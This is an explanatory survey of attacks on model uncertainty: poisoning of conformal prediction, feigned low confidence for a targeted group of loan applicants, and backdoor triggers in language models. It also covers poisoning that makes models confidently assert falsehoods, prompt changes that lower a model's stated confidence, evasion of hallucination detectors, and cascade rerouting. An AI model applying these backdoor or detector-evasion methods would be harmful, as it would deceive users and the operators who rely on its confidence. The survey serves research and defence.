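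*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) found that ordinary test images differ in how hard they are to attack by poisoning the training data, and that the trained model's confidence in the true label doesn't predict which are hard. A measure that follows the model's predictions throughout training worked better on CIFAR-10 but was inconsistent on TinyImageNet, a larger dataset. This suggests that a developer can't find the vulnerable inputs just by looking for low confidence. The results concern attacks that flip labels, though, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison for attacks on confidence.

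### Changing the size of a label set

Li and colleagues made the first poisoning attack on conformal prediction. Their black-box attacker trains a substitute model on similar data and cannot observe the victim's training or alter test inputs. They also consider a white-box attacker who knows the training data and the network's architecture.

The attacker first splits the substitute data into a training part and a calibration part. A small share of the training part, $D_p$, is then replaced with poisoned versions $\tilde{D}_p$, and the rest, $D_c$, stays clean. For an underconfidence attack on $V$ target inputs $X_v$ with true labels $Y_v$, the attacker wants

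$$\max_{\tilde{D}_p} \; \sum_{v=1}^{V} \Bigl( |C(X_v)| + \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}(X_v) = Y_v] + \mathbb{1}[Y_v \in C(X_v)] \Bigr),$$

where the label set $C$ and the prediction $\hat{y}$ come from a model trained on $\tilde{D}_p \cup D_c$. The first term counts the labels in each target's set. The second rewards a correct prediction, and the third rewards a set that contains the true label. The last two keep the attack inconspicuous, because the predictions stay right and the sets still cover the truth.

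No gradient method can work on this directly. The number of labels in a set changes in whole steps, and whether a label belongs depends on a threshold that the method finds by sorting the calibration scores. Li and colleagues therefore drop the threshold and compare the target's scores with the calibration scores one by one. Write $S(x, Y)$ for the score of label $Y$ on input $x$, where a low score means a good fit, $Y_a$ for the labels that the attacker wants to add, and $m = \lceil (1-\alpha) n \rceil$ for the number of calibration examples to compare with. The new loss, which the attacker minimises, is

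$$\ell = \sum_{v} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \sum_{Y \in C(X_v) \cup Y_a} \max\bigl(S(X_v, Y) - S(X_i, Y_i),\, 0\bigr) + \sum_v \max\Bigl(\max_{Y \neq Y_v} f_Y(X_v) - f_{Y_v}(X_v),\, -\beta\Bigr).$$

The first part is positive whenever a wanted label has a higher score than a calibration example. This part includes the labels already in the set, so the true label stays if it was there to begin with. The second part preserves the prediction by requiring the model's output for the true label, $f_{Y_v}$, to exceed every other output by at least $\beta$.

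In the hospital example with nine calibration scans, the threshold was 0.75 and the doubtful scan's set was {benign, malignant}. The label "inflamed" had a probability of 0.20, so its score was 0.80, just above the threshold. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the loss compares this score with $m = 8$ calibration scores. If these are the eight lowest, the differences are 0.76, 0.72, 0.65, 0.58, 0.50, 0.39, 0.22 and 0.05, which total 3.87. "Inflamed" enters the set once its score falls to 0.75, when the total is still 3.47. Minimizing the loss therefore keeps lowering the score long after the attack has succeeded on the substitute model. This probably helps the attacker, because the victim's model will have somewhat different scores and a different threshold.

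An overconfidence attack does the reverse and raises the scores of unwanted labels until only the predicted label remains.

### Avoiding a new training run for every attempt

The attacker still has to know what model each batch of poison would produce. Training a network from scratch after every small adjustment to the poison would take far too long, and each run would end with slightly different parameters, depending on the random starting point and the settings.

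To deal with the second problem, Li and colleagues look for poison that works even on an unfavourable version of the model:

$$\min_{\tilde{D}_p} \; \max_{\|\zeta\| \le \rho} \; \ell(\theta + \zeta).$$

Here $\theta$ contains the poisoned model's parameters, and $\zeta$ is the small shift, of length at most $\rho$, that hurts the attack most. One step along the gradient of $\ell$ approximates $\zeta$. With 0.5% and 1% of the training data poisoned, including $\zeta$ improved the reduction in set size by only one and two percentage points, respectively, while the results had standard errors of three to five points.

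For the first problem they use influence functions, a tool from statistics that estimates how a fitted model would change if its data changed slightly. At the trained parameters $\theta^*$, the gradients of all the training examples cancel out. Swapping some examples for others upsets this balance by

$$g = \sum_{\tilde{z} \in \tilde{D}_p} \nabla_\theta\, l(\tilde{z}, \theta^*) - \sum_{z \in D_p} \nabla_\theta\, l(z, \theta^*),$$

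where $l$ is the loss on one example. The parameters then have to move until the gradients cancel again. The second-order estimate of where they end up is $\theta^* - H^{-1} g$, where the Hessian $H$ contains the second derivatives of the total loss. The first-order estimate replaces $H^{-1}$ with a small constant $\tau$, which gives $\theta^* - \tau g$.

Suppose a model has one parameter, which it fits to the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8 by minimising half the squared distance to each. The best value is their mean, 5. Now replace 8 with 12. The gradient for a number $z$ is $\theta - z$, which is −7 for the new number and −3 for the old one, so $g = -4$. Each of the four numbers adds 1 to the second derivative, so $H = 4$. The estimate is $5 - (-4)/4 = 6$, which is exactly the new mean. It is exact because the loss is quadratic. For a neural network the estimate is only approximate, and the error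 bounds that Li and colleagues prove assume a locally convex loss and grow with the number of poisoned examples and the size of each change. (If the attacker removes examples and puts nothing in their place, the same formula estimates the effect of deletion.)

The attacker can now choose the poison without retraining. Since the parameters move in the direction $-g$, the attack's loss falls fastest if $g$ points the same way as the gradient of that loss. The attacker therefore adjusts the poison images to maximise the cosine of the angle between $g$ and this gradient. When the victim trains on these images, each step that fits them also tends to change the target's label set as the attacker wants.

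The table compares both versions with MetaPoison, an earlier method that relies on retraining. It shows by what percentage an overconfidence attack on CIFAR-10 shrank the targets' sets, and how long the poison took to compute.

| Training data poisoned | First-order | Second-order | MetaPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 36%, 13 min | 38%, 96 min | 31%, 233 min |
| 1% | 39%, 15 min | 40%, 180 min | 36%, 300 min |
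| 2% | 46%, 19 min | 48%, 369 min | 38%, 495 min |

The second-order estimate takes up to 19 times as long as the first-order one and gains at most two points. An approximate direction is evidently enough, so the attack is feasible on a single graphics card.

### Set sizes, coverage and defences

Li and colleagues poisoned between 0.5% and 8% of the training images and changed each pixel by at most 16/255, twice the largest change that Ledda and colleagues allowed in their test-time attacks. The victims trained their networks from scratch, kept 10% of the data for calibration and set a coverage target of 90%.

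HPS, one of the conformal methods tested, takes its scores directly from the softmax output, as in the hospital example. With HPS, the overconfidence attack poisoned 2% of the training images and cut the average size of the CIFAR-10 targets' prediction sets by 48%, from 2.0 labels to about 1.04. With RAPS, a conformal method designed to avoid very large sets, the average fell by 54%, from 2.84 labels to about 1.3. Random noise in place of the crafted changes gave reductions below 32%. On Tiny-ImageNet, the underconfidence attack also enlarged the targets' sets by more than noise did.

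Most predicted labels stayed the same, and the prediction sets contained the true label about as often as a clean model's did. Li and colleagues present this as evidence of stealth, but split conformal prediction gives any model the promised average coverage if the attacker leaves the calibration and test examples unchanged.

They also tried three existing defences against ordinary poisoning. MaxUp trains on randomly altered copies of each image and concentrates on the copy with the highest loss. Adversarial Poisoning has the developer create poison during training so that the model learns to resist it. EPIC drops examples with unusual gradients. The table shows how much the overconfidence attack still shrank the prediction sets on CIFAR-10 with 2% of the images poisoned. APS adapts the set size to the difficulty of each input, and RSCP is designed to withstand altered test inputs.

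| Defence | HPS | APS | RAPS | RSCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 47% | 54% | 49% |
| MaxUp | 34% | 32% | 49% | 26% |
| Adversarial Poisoning | 39% | 28% | 41% | 24% |
| EPIC | 38% | 33% | 42% | 38% |

Adversarial Poisoning combined with RSCP halved the attack's effect, so Li and colleagues' description of the existing defences as ineffective is too strong for some combinations. But no defence brought the reduction below 24%, and RSCP alone gave no protection.

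These figures are all for split conformal prediction. Full conformal prediction has no separate calibration set. It refits the model for each candidate label with the new example included, then checks whether that example fits about as well as the training examples do. This requires the training data to be exchangeable with the test data, so altered training images can break the guarantee, and a check of coverage might reveal the attack. Li and colleagues suggest inserting genuine, unaltered examples instead, but expect this to be weak and to require many examples. They also suggest attacking developers who fine-tune a pre-trained model that the attacker knows. They say the attack also works on full conformal prediction, but the conference paper gives no set sizes for it and leaves the details to a longer version.

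### How one group can get useless sets

Average coverage can stay the same while the prediction sets become worthless for the patients the attacker targets. Suppose the hospital examines 1,000 patients with a promised coverage of 80%, and the attacker targets 100 who share some feature, such as a rare tissue type. The table gives the number of patients whose set contains the true diagnosis.

| | 900 other patients | 100 targeted patients | All 1,000 |
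|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 720 (80%) | 80 (80%) | 800 (80%) |
| Overconfidence attack | 765 (85%) | 35 (35%) | 800 (80%) |
| Underconfidence attack | 700 (78%) | 100 (100%) | 800 (80%) |

In the overconfidence attack, the poisoned model gives the targeted patients' true diagnoses very low probabilities, so a targeted patient with a malignant tumour may get the prediction set {benign}. Some calibration scans come from the same kind of patient, so their scores rise too, which raises the threshold. The other patients' prediction sets then become a little wider and cover the true diagnosis more often, which makes up for the misses in the small targeted group.

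In the underconfidence attack, the model gives each of the three diagnoses a probability of about a third for the targeted patients, so the set includes all three. Each set contains the correct diagnosis and counts as a success, but it doesn't help the doctor narrow down the diagnosis. The hospital could find the overconfidence attack by measuring coverage separately for this group, if it knew which group to look at. It would also have to compare set sizes to find the underconfidence attack.

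Even that doesn't help if the target is a single patient, because one additional miss in 1,000 changes coverage by only 0.1 percentage points, far less than the normal variation between samples. Li and colleagues target chosen inputs of this kind, and they note that an attacker could also use their method to make coverage unequal between groups.

### A model owner who feigns doubt

Outsiders can also use poisoning to make a system decline to answer. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 attack by Lorenz and colleagues in which poisoned data make a model pass many of its inputs on to people, at considerable cost to its owner. The paper itself focuses on owners who want this to happen to certain customers. For example, regulators might notice if a lender openly rejected applications from a group it prefers not to serve. To appear cautious without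 formally rejecting anyone, the lender could instead train its model to report low confidence for the group, then put these applicants through a long review with extra requirements until many give up.

The lender controls the whole training process, so it doesn't need poisoned examples. The attack, called Mirage, starts with a well-calibrated model and fine-tunes it with two losses. Outside the chosen group, the model trains on the usual loss. Inside the group, training pulls the model's probabilities towards a target distribution that is almost uniform but slightly favours the true label $y$. With $K$ classes and a bias $b$ between 0 and 1, the target is

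$$t(k) = \begin{cases} b + \dfrac{1-b}{K} & \text{if } k = y, \\[2mm] \dfrac{1-b}{K} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A loan applicant will either repay or not, so $K = 2$, and $b = 0.2$ gives a confidence of 0.60 in the right answer. If the lender reviews every application with confidence below 0.70 by hand, it will review the whole chosen group, although the model still predicts correctly who will repay. The bias $b$ keeps the predicted labels right. In a test with $b = 0$ on photographs from CIFAR-100, accuracy within the chosen group fell from 92% to 6%, which an ordinary accuracy check would reveal.

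Rabanser and colleagues tested Mirage with biases from 0.10 to 0.20. The table's last column gives the gap between accuracy and confidence in the bin that contains the lowered scores.

| Task | Group made uncertain | Share of data | Accuracy in group | ECE, all data | Gap in that bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment | Under 35, credit score below 600, home improvement loan | 2.2% | 93.61% → 93.73% | 0.009 → 0.029 | 0.114 |
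| Income above $50,000 | Married, in professional jobs | 8.4% | 76.32% → 76.25% | 0.011 → 0.023 | 0.092 |
| Age from a photograph | White men | 22.9% | 61.68% → 61.75% | 0.067 → 0.173 | 0.329 |
| Objects in 20 categories | Willows, within "trees" | 1.0% | 91.98% → 92.15% | 0.066 → 0.182 | 0.585 |

Accuracy barely changed in any of the four tasks, so an accuracy audit would not detect the attack. Calibration got worse, and the proposed defence is to measure it.

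The attack on the willows raised the overall expected calibration error by 0.116. Changing the confidence of 1% of the predictions can shift that error by at most 0.02, so most of the increase must come from other photographs. Rabanser and colleagues observe elsewhere that confidence also falls for inputs just outside the chosen region, because a network's outputs change smoothly. An owner who limited this spillover would raise the overall error much less.

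### A calibration audit that keeps the model secret

A lender won't want to hand its model to an auditor, and an auditor can't trust confidence scores that the lender reports itself. *Confidential Guardian* gets around this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method by which one party convinces another that a statement about hidden information is true without revealing anything else. It works as follows:

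1. The lender commits to its model, which means that it can't exchange the model for another one later.
2. The auditor supplies a reference set of labelled examples. For each one, the lender proves that the reported probabilities really came from the committed model.
3. The lender sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and proves that it did so correctly.
4. It proves whether the gap between accuracy and confidence in every bin is below a public limit. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

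Proving that the model computed its outputs correctly, as the second step does, would not be enough. Rabanser and colleagues show that an owner can take any ordinary feed-forward network and add neurons that respond to a chosen range of inputs and shift the logits for those inputs, without changing any other outputs. The false uncertainty is then part of the model, so a correct computation reproduces it.

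Every bin needs testing because a small group hardly affects the overall error. Rabanser and colleagues suggest tolerating an overall error of between 0.01 and 0.03. With a limit of 0.03, both attacked models that judge people's finances would pass, at 0.029 and 0.023, and the two image models would fail even before the attack. The bin test would catch all four attacked models, because the gaps in their targeted bins are much larger than 0.03, but it would also raise false alarms. If a bin holds 25 predictions with a confidence of 0.6 and the model is perfectly calibrated, the measured accuracy will still be off by 0.1 or more about 30% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat a failed audit as a reason to investigate, not as proof of bad intent.

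The owner can make the attack harder to detect by choosing a larger bias $b$, but this makes the attack less useful. For the willows, raising $b$ from 0.15 to 0.50 reduced the gap in the targeted bin from 0.585 to 0.157. The willows' lowered scores also overlapped more with the scores of other photographs, so a cut-off that rejects the willows would also reject more of the others.

The time and communication required depend on the size of the network. On a laptop, the loan model took 0.42 seconds and 2.8 megabytes of communication per reference example, or about an hour for the test's 9,000 examples. The network that predicts ages would take an estimated 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes per photograph, or 18 days and six terabytes for its 4,741 reference photographs.

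The audit also depends on who is in the reference set. As Rabanser and colleagues removed more of the targeted group from it, the attack became steadily harder to detect. An auditor who doesn't suspect discrimination against young applicants for home improvement loans may have too few of them in the reference set to notice it, and the lender has no reason to point them out.

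## Attacks on the confidence of language models

The classifiers in the earlier attacks output one probability per class, which users can read as a confidence score. A language model outputs text, so its users have to choose how to get a score from it. They can look at its token probabilities, ask it to state a percentage, or ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. This choice also determines what an attacker can see and change.

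### Three ways to read confidence

At each step, a language model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns these logits into probabilities. For a multiple-choice question, the confidence score is usually the probability of the letter the model picks. For a longer answer, a common score is the inverse perplexity, which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the score is the cube root of 0.36, or 0.71. Formento, Foo and Ng (2025) point out in *Confidence Elicitation* that commercial services often return only text, so an outsider can't see these probabilities. Anyone with a copy of an open model can compute them, and can change them by training the model further.

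Every user can see a stated percentage, or verbal confidence, so an attacker can change a few words of the prompt, ask again and check whether the number has changed.

The third method measures how much a model's repeated answers agree. Semantic entropy, a popular version, groups the answers by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups. In the variant that *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) uses to check a single claim, the model answers 25 times and a second model judges whether each answer supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. If 20 answers support it and 5 contradict it, the entropy is 0.50. If all 25 agree, the entropy is zero, even if they are all wrong. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) found in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* that the usual estimate of semantic entropy is too low, so the method tends to understate uncertainty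 even without an attack. An attacker can also measure agreement by sampling answers, but each measurement takes many queries.

### A trigger that flattens the probabilities

Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty is Fragile*, attacked token probabilities with a backdoor. (The lead author is not the Zeng behind the attacks on out-of-distribution images.) A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, learned in training, that a trigger in the input sets off. The attacker fine-tunes an open model, and the victim then uses the altered copy. The model behaves normally unless a multiple-choice question contains the trigger. When the trigger is present, the model spreads its probability almost evenly over the options but still picks the one it would have picked otherwise.

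The attacker needs no correct answers. The clean model first answers every question, and its own answers become the training labels. Half the questions then receive the trigger. For those, the loss is

$$\lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U \,\|\, P) - \log P(\hat{y}),$$

where $P$ contains the model's probabilities for the options, $U$ gives every option the same probability, and $\hat{y}$ is the clean model's answer. The first term flattens the probabilities and the second keeps $\hat{y}$ in the lead. The best compromise between them follows the same formula as in Cheng and colleagues' attack on image classifiers. With six options and $\lambda = 10$, for example, $\hat{y}$ would get 0.24 and each other option 0.15. The entropy would be 1.77, just below the maximum of 1.79.

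Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned four open models (Qwen2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Yi-34B) on 2,000 general questions and tested them on a summarisation task that was not in the training data. They tried three kinds of trigger: a short inserted string, a small rewording of the phrase that introduces the answer, and instructions rewritten in Shakespearean style. The inserted string succeeded on 100% of questions for three models and 97.2% for Yi-34B, and the other two triggers gave similar results. For Qwen2-7B, the success rate levelled off after about 1,000 training examples.

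An attack counts as a success here if the uncertainty rises at all, so these success rates don't measure how much it rose. Zeng and colleagues measured uncertainty by both entropy and the size of a conformal prediction set, and reported the lower of the two success rates.

The backdoor mostly carried over to new settings. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the rate stayed at 100% for three models and fell to 76.8% for Mistral. On medical exam questions with four options instead of six, the rate was 57.2% for Mistral and high for the others. A trigger with no effect would raise the entropy on about half the questions by chance, so Mistral's result on medical questions may be weak evidence of transfer. The evidence is stronger if the 57.2% refers to set sizes, which change less easily.

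Attempts to remove the backdoor from Mistral did little. The trigger still worked on every question after fine-tuning on 2,000 clean examples, and on 98% of them after a filter had deleted words that looked out of place. Removing the 20% of parameters closest to zero lowered the rate to 76.8%. All these results are for multiple-choice questions. Zeng and colleagues note that even defining the right amount of uncertainty is harder for free text.

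Backdoors can also make a model sound more certain than it should. *AutoBackdoor* (2025) used 100 poisoned examples to make models assert a false claim about a well-known company whenever a trigger appeared. This succeeded in 95% of tests on Llama 3.1, all tests on Mistral and 44% on Qwen2.5. The answers were fluent and confidently worded, though this is not the same as a measured confidence score. If such a model repeats the same falsehood every time, semantic entropy would be close to zero and would not flag the answer as unreliable.

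### Lowering the percentage a model states

Attacks on verbal confidence need no access to the model's training or parameters. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu tried to lower the percentage a model gives along with its answer. They mainly tested Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, on medical questions, questions that invite common misconceptions, and yes-or-no questions that require several reasoning steps. The models gave their confidence in four ways: directly, after step-by-step reasoning, after rating each step separately, or as an average over several answers.

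Four of the attacks change the wording of a prompt while keeping its meaning similar. One replaces words with synonyms, and another also makes small changes to the spelling. Both delete each word in turn to see how much the stated confidence changes, then start with the words whose deletion changes it most. Of the other two, one makes random typos and the other randomly replaces, swaps and removes words. Both keep the changes that help the attack.

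These attacks lowered confidence on between 3% and 85% of questions, depending on the dataset, the model, the attack and how the model was asked for its confidence. Where they worked, confidence fell by about 20 percentage points on average. The models were most vulnerable when they rated each step separately, which also gave the lowest confidence before any attack. The table gives the results for the two stronger models in the study, averaged over all datasets and ways of asking.

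| Model | Attack | Average drop (points) | Questions affected | Drop where affected (points) | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | Random word changes | 4.7 | 32.5% | 13.2 | 26.6% | 61.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | Synonyms and spelling | 4.2 | 27.3% | 13.7 | 13.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-4o | Random word changes | 4.8 | 37.9% | 11.1 | 13.3% | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o | Synonyms and spelling | 6.6 | 46.7% | 11.9 | 25.0% | 58.4% |

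Unlike the calibration attacks on image classifiers, these attacks often changed the answer as well. In some tests, they changed the answer to every question that the model had originally answered correctly. The largest falls in confidence came on questions where the answer changed. A user who compared answers before and after would therefore notice many of the attacks.

An attacker who can edit the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, can do more damage than one who can only edit the question. Random word changes in the system prompt lowered confidence by 11.2 points on average. Obadinma and Zhu also built triggers that work on many questions. A genetic algorithm starts with random words related to uncertainty, keeps the combinations that lower confidence most, and recombines them over many generations. The best trigger lowered average confidence by 29.5 points.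 Across all tests, though, the average drop was 10.3 points for Llama-3-8B and only 1.6 for GPT-3.5.

Optimised triggers changed 55.9% of Llama-3-8B's correct answers, but unoptimised words on the same theme changed 45.2%. Most of the damage to the answers therefore came from simply adding irrelevant words, although optimising the words clearly helped to lower confidence.

Stated confidence also changed little when the questions were damaged. When Obadinma and Zhu deleted words from the questions one at a time, the answers changed more and more often, but average confidence stayed within 15 points of its original value even with most of the question gone. Existing attacks designed to reduce accuracy lowered confidence by at most 5%. If stated confidence stays almost as high when a question becomes unreadable, it doesn't properly reflect the model's uncertainty, so this stability shouldn't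 be mistaken for robustness. Some of the falls in confidence under attack may be appropriate, because the altered questions are harder to understand.

The defences they tried were designed for other attacks on prompts. Paraphrasing rewrites the prompt before the model sees it, and SmoothLLM makes random changes to several copies of the prompt and combines the answers. Both also changed the stated confidence on ordinary prompts. Paraphrasing raised Llama-3-8B's average confidence on the yes-or-no questions by 24.8 points without any attack. On medical prompts that contained a fluently worded trigger, it left confidence 34.5 points below normal. Without a defence, triggers of this kind had lowered confidence by at most 16.7 points in any test. Two filters meant to reject suspicious prompts let most of the attacks through.

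Obadinma and Zhu tested only attacks that lower confidence, because the models already stated high confidence and there was little room to raise it. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) later traced inflated verbal confidence in two models to a small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, and improved calibration by intervening on them. An attacker with access to the parameters could presumably strengthen the same components to raise confidence, but the paper did not test this.

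### Stated confidence as a guide for ordinary attacks

Formento and colleagues use a model's stated confidence to find changes to a text that make the model answer wrongly. An attacker who sees only the model's answers can't tell whether a change has brought the model closer to a mistake. Earlier attacks of this kind therefore alter the text heavily until the answer changes, then undo as much of the alteration as they can. If the model also states its confidence, the attacker can start from the original text and look for changes that lower the confidence until the answer is wrong.

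The attack prompts the model for several guesses (20 for most tasks), then for a confidence level for each, from "lowest" to "highest". It gives each guess points according to its level and treats each class's share of the points as that class's probability. It then tries synonyms for up to five words, keeping a replacement if it lowers the probability of the current answer. In one example, the probability of "negative" for a favourable film review rose from 0.13 to 0.33 after one replacement and to 0.78 after the second, when the answer changed.

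The table compares this attack with SSPAttack, an earlier method that uses only the model's answers. The tasks are judging film reviews, sorting news stories and answering yes-or-no questions.

| Model | Task | SSPAttack success | Confidence-guided success | SSPAttack queries per success | Confidence-guided queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Reviews | 9.7% | 19.7% | 83 | 26 |
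| Llama-3-8B | News | 26.7% | 30.7% | 153 | 42 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes or no | 29.7% | 45.7% | 20 | 11 |
| Mistral-7B | Reviews | 14.1% | 17.9% | 73 | 25 |
| Mistral-7B | News | 20.0% | 38.3% | 159 | 43 |
| Mistral-7B | Yes or no | 31.0% | 39.3% | 21 | 11 |

The saving in queries applies to successful attacks. When failures are also counted, the guided attack averaged 22 queries on film reviews with Llama, while SSPAttack averaged 11.

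Formento and colleagues expect such attacks to become more powerful as models become better calibrated. Their results suggest that good confidence estimates are not essential, since the attacker only needs a score that tends to fall before the answer changes. The guided attack succeeded most often on the yes-or-no questions, where the models' confidence was worst at separating the classes. Those questions were also the hardest for the models, which got only about 60% right, so many answers were probably easy to change.

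Asking a model for its confidence may also make the model easier to argue out of a correct belief. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) tested models against several rounds of argument. In 12 of 18 combinations of model and dataset, models gave in more easily when they also had to state their confidence. When a model changed its belief, its confidence had fallen from round to round, which would show an attacker that the arguments were working.

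### Hallucination detectors

Operators use uncertainty to catch hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. Some also hope to catch attacks this way. *Injecting Falsehoods* (2025) studied attackers who tamper with a prompt to get a false answer, and found that successful attacks came with higher uncertainty, as measured by token probability, perplexity and entropy. But those attackers weren't trying to control the uncertainty. The dropout detector for images also worked until Carlini and Wagner designed an attack against it, so this result is little evidence that uncertainty would expose an attacker who knows about the detector.

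Recent work has begun to study such attackers. *CORVUS* (2026) tests detectors that use a model's internal activations, running them on a model adapted to disguise the signals they rely on. *H-Node Attack and Defense in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that pushes activations towards the pattern associated with hallucination, and reports that the defender's probe registers less than 10% of the injected signal. Both attacks require access to the model's internals, which users of a commercial service don't have.

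Attackers can also raise a model's uncertainty to waste computation. Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps, and their uncertainty normally falls as they approach an answer. *Chatter Attack* (2026) optimises for high entropy in the predicted tokens, which keeps the model uncertain about its reasoning and uses up the operator's computing resources.

### Queries passed to a stronger model

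To save money, some providers use a cascade, in which a small, cheap model answers first and the system passes the query to a larger model only if the small model's confidence is below a threshold. A user can get the larger model's answer to every query by lowering the small model's confidence, and the provider pays for the extra computation.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Forced Deferral*, did this for models that answer questions about images. The attacker shrinks the image slightly and surrounds it with a patterned border 16 pixels wide, which takes up about 14% of the picture. The same border works on any image, so the attacker computes it only once. To do so, the attacker needs the small model's logits, but not the provider's threshold or confidence score.

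The attacker flattens the small model's token probabilities to lower every likely score at once. The target is the model's own output on the clean image after temperature scaling with $T$ set to 3 or 4. With $T = 3$, the logits 3, 1 and 0 from the earlier example give a top probability of 0.53 instead of 0.84. Scaling keeps the tokens in the same order, which helps keep the question answerable. When Liu and colleagues aimed for maximum entropy instead, the cascade answered no more questions correctly than it had without an attack.

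The table gives the average scores on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, before and after adding the border. Word overlap compares five sampled answers.

| Confidence score | Gemma4-E2B | Qwen3-VL-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer token | 0.87 → 0.04 | 0.73 → 0.09 |
| Inverse perplexity | 0.86 → 0.49 | 0.80 → 0.59 |
| Word overlap | 0.55 → 0.30 | 0.48 → 0.24 |

The word-overlap score includes each answer's overlap with itself, so it can't fall below 0.2, and a score of 0.24 means the five answers had almost no words in common. They could still agree in meaning, which semantic entropy measures. The answer probability falls so far that a provider could notice. The model picks its most likely token, so if that token has a probability of 0.04, the model has spread its probability over at least 25 tokens, most of which can't be valid answer letters.

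The cascade sent nearly all the altered queries to the large model at most threshold settings, and compressing the images or adding noise didn't restore normal behaviour. The attack also improved the answers. On one test of 117 questions, with a threshold meant to pass on 10% of queries, the Gemma cascade got 105 right instead of 87. A border trained on one dataset worked on two others, and the attack was still effective with a large model from a different family. These transfer tests kept the same small model, so they don't show whether a border made for one small model works on another.

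*Rerouting LLM Routers* (2025) showed that attackers can also manipulate systems that choose a model before any answer exists. In *When Efficiency Backfires*, Sun, Chen and Li (2026) studied text cascades in which a separate small model judges whether an answer is good enough. The attacker adds text to the end of the query, one part to make the cascade's cheap model answer wrongly and another to steer the judge. The attack optimises the two parts in turn, and when optimising the second it gives priority to changes that preserve the wrong answer.

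This lets the attacker keep a query from reaching the large model or force it there. The error rate of a two-model cascade exceeds the large model's by the share of queries that stop at the small model, times the difference between the two models' error rates on those queries. If 70% of queries stop at the small model, and the error rates on them are 10% for the small model and 6% for the large one, the cascade's error rate is 2.8 percentage points higher than the large model's. If an attack raises the share to 95% and the error rates to 40% and 10%, it is 28.5 points higher.

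Sun and colleagues report that accuracy fell by up to 84.6% and token cost rose by up to 148.9%. These are the largest effects across 33 cascades, so the effects on a typical cascade would be smaller.

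## Defences and what they guarantee

A developer can defend an uncertainty estimate by changing the model or its scores and testing the result against known attacks. But a defence that passes these tests can still fail against a new attack, as the dropout alarm did. Another option is a certificate, a proof that no attack within stated limits can do more than a certain amount of damage. A certificate also covers future attacks, but only those within these limits.

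### Repairing the scores

Obadinma and colleagues tested a dozen defences and recalibration methods, including two defences of their own, against the black-box version of their maximum miscalibration attack.

In calibration attack adversarial training (CAAT), the developer runs white-box calibration attacks on each training batch of images and trains the model only on the attacked images. The model predicts the same labels for these images as for the originals, but its confidence is too high or too low.

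Compression scaling leaves the model as it is and changes the confidence it reports. It assumes that a good classifier is usually right and usually confident, so attackers do most of their damage by lowering scores. The method divides the range of confidence into equal bins and maps each bin $b$ to a higher and narrower bin $b'$. A confidence of $p$ becomes

$$p_{\text{new}} = \min(b') + \frac{p - \min(b)}{\mathrm{range}(b)} \cdot \mathrm{range}(b').$$

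For example, if the bin from 0.4 to 0.6 maps to the bin from 0.84 to 0.88, a confidence of 0.5 becomes 0.86. The method then finds, for each input, the temperature that produces the new confidence.

The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) after the attack. Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA) is an earlier defence that adjusts the model's outputs to mislead attackers who use its scores to guide their queries.

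| Defence | ResNet, CIFAR-100 | ResNet, Caltech-101 | ResNet, traffic signs | ViT, CIFAR-100 | ViT, Caltech-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.606 | 0.397 | 0.419 | 0.616 | 0.415 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.643 | 0.347 | 0.396 | 0.568 | 0.313 |
| CAAT | 0.504 | 0.264 | 0.324 | 0.537 | 0.316 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 0.431 | 0.079 | 0.160 | 0.519 | 0.229 |
| AAA | 0.225 | 0.100 | 0.071 | 0.200 | 0.196 |
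| Compression scaling | 0.218 | 0.065 | 0.097 | 0.137 | 0.068 |

Temperature scaling reduced the ResNet's ECE on unaltered CIFAR-100 photographs to 0.034, but under attack the ECE was slightly higher than with no defence. A single temperature, fitted to unaltered data, can't correct an attack that lowers some scores and raises others.

CAAT did worse than ordinary adversarial training in all five cases, even though it trains on the same kind of attack that the test used, possibly because it learns from the white-box attack, which was usually weaker than the black-box one. However, CAAT preserved more accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet's accuracy was 88.1% with no defence, 84.2% with CAAT and 79.0% with ordinary adversarial training.

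Compression scaling has the lowest error in four of the five columns, but ECE makes it look better than it is. The method squeezes low scores into a high, narrow range, which moves a model some way towards giving every input the same confidence. A model that did so fully could have an ECE of zero, even under attack, and still be useless for finding errors. If the new bins keep the order of the old ones, compression scaling also can't undo the damage from Attack on Confidence Estimation (ACE), which changes the ranking.

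AAA works by misleading an attacker who searches through queries, so its results give little evidence of how well it defends against an attacker who has the model's parameters and can compute gradients.

### Whether ordinary adversarial training helps

Ordinary adversarial training predates attacks on uncertainty. At each step the developer alters the training images to raise the loss as much as possible within the perturbation budget, and then adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to lower it:

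$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Bigl[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Bigr].$$

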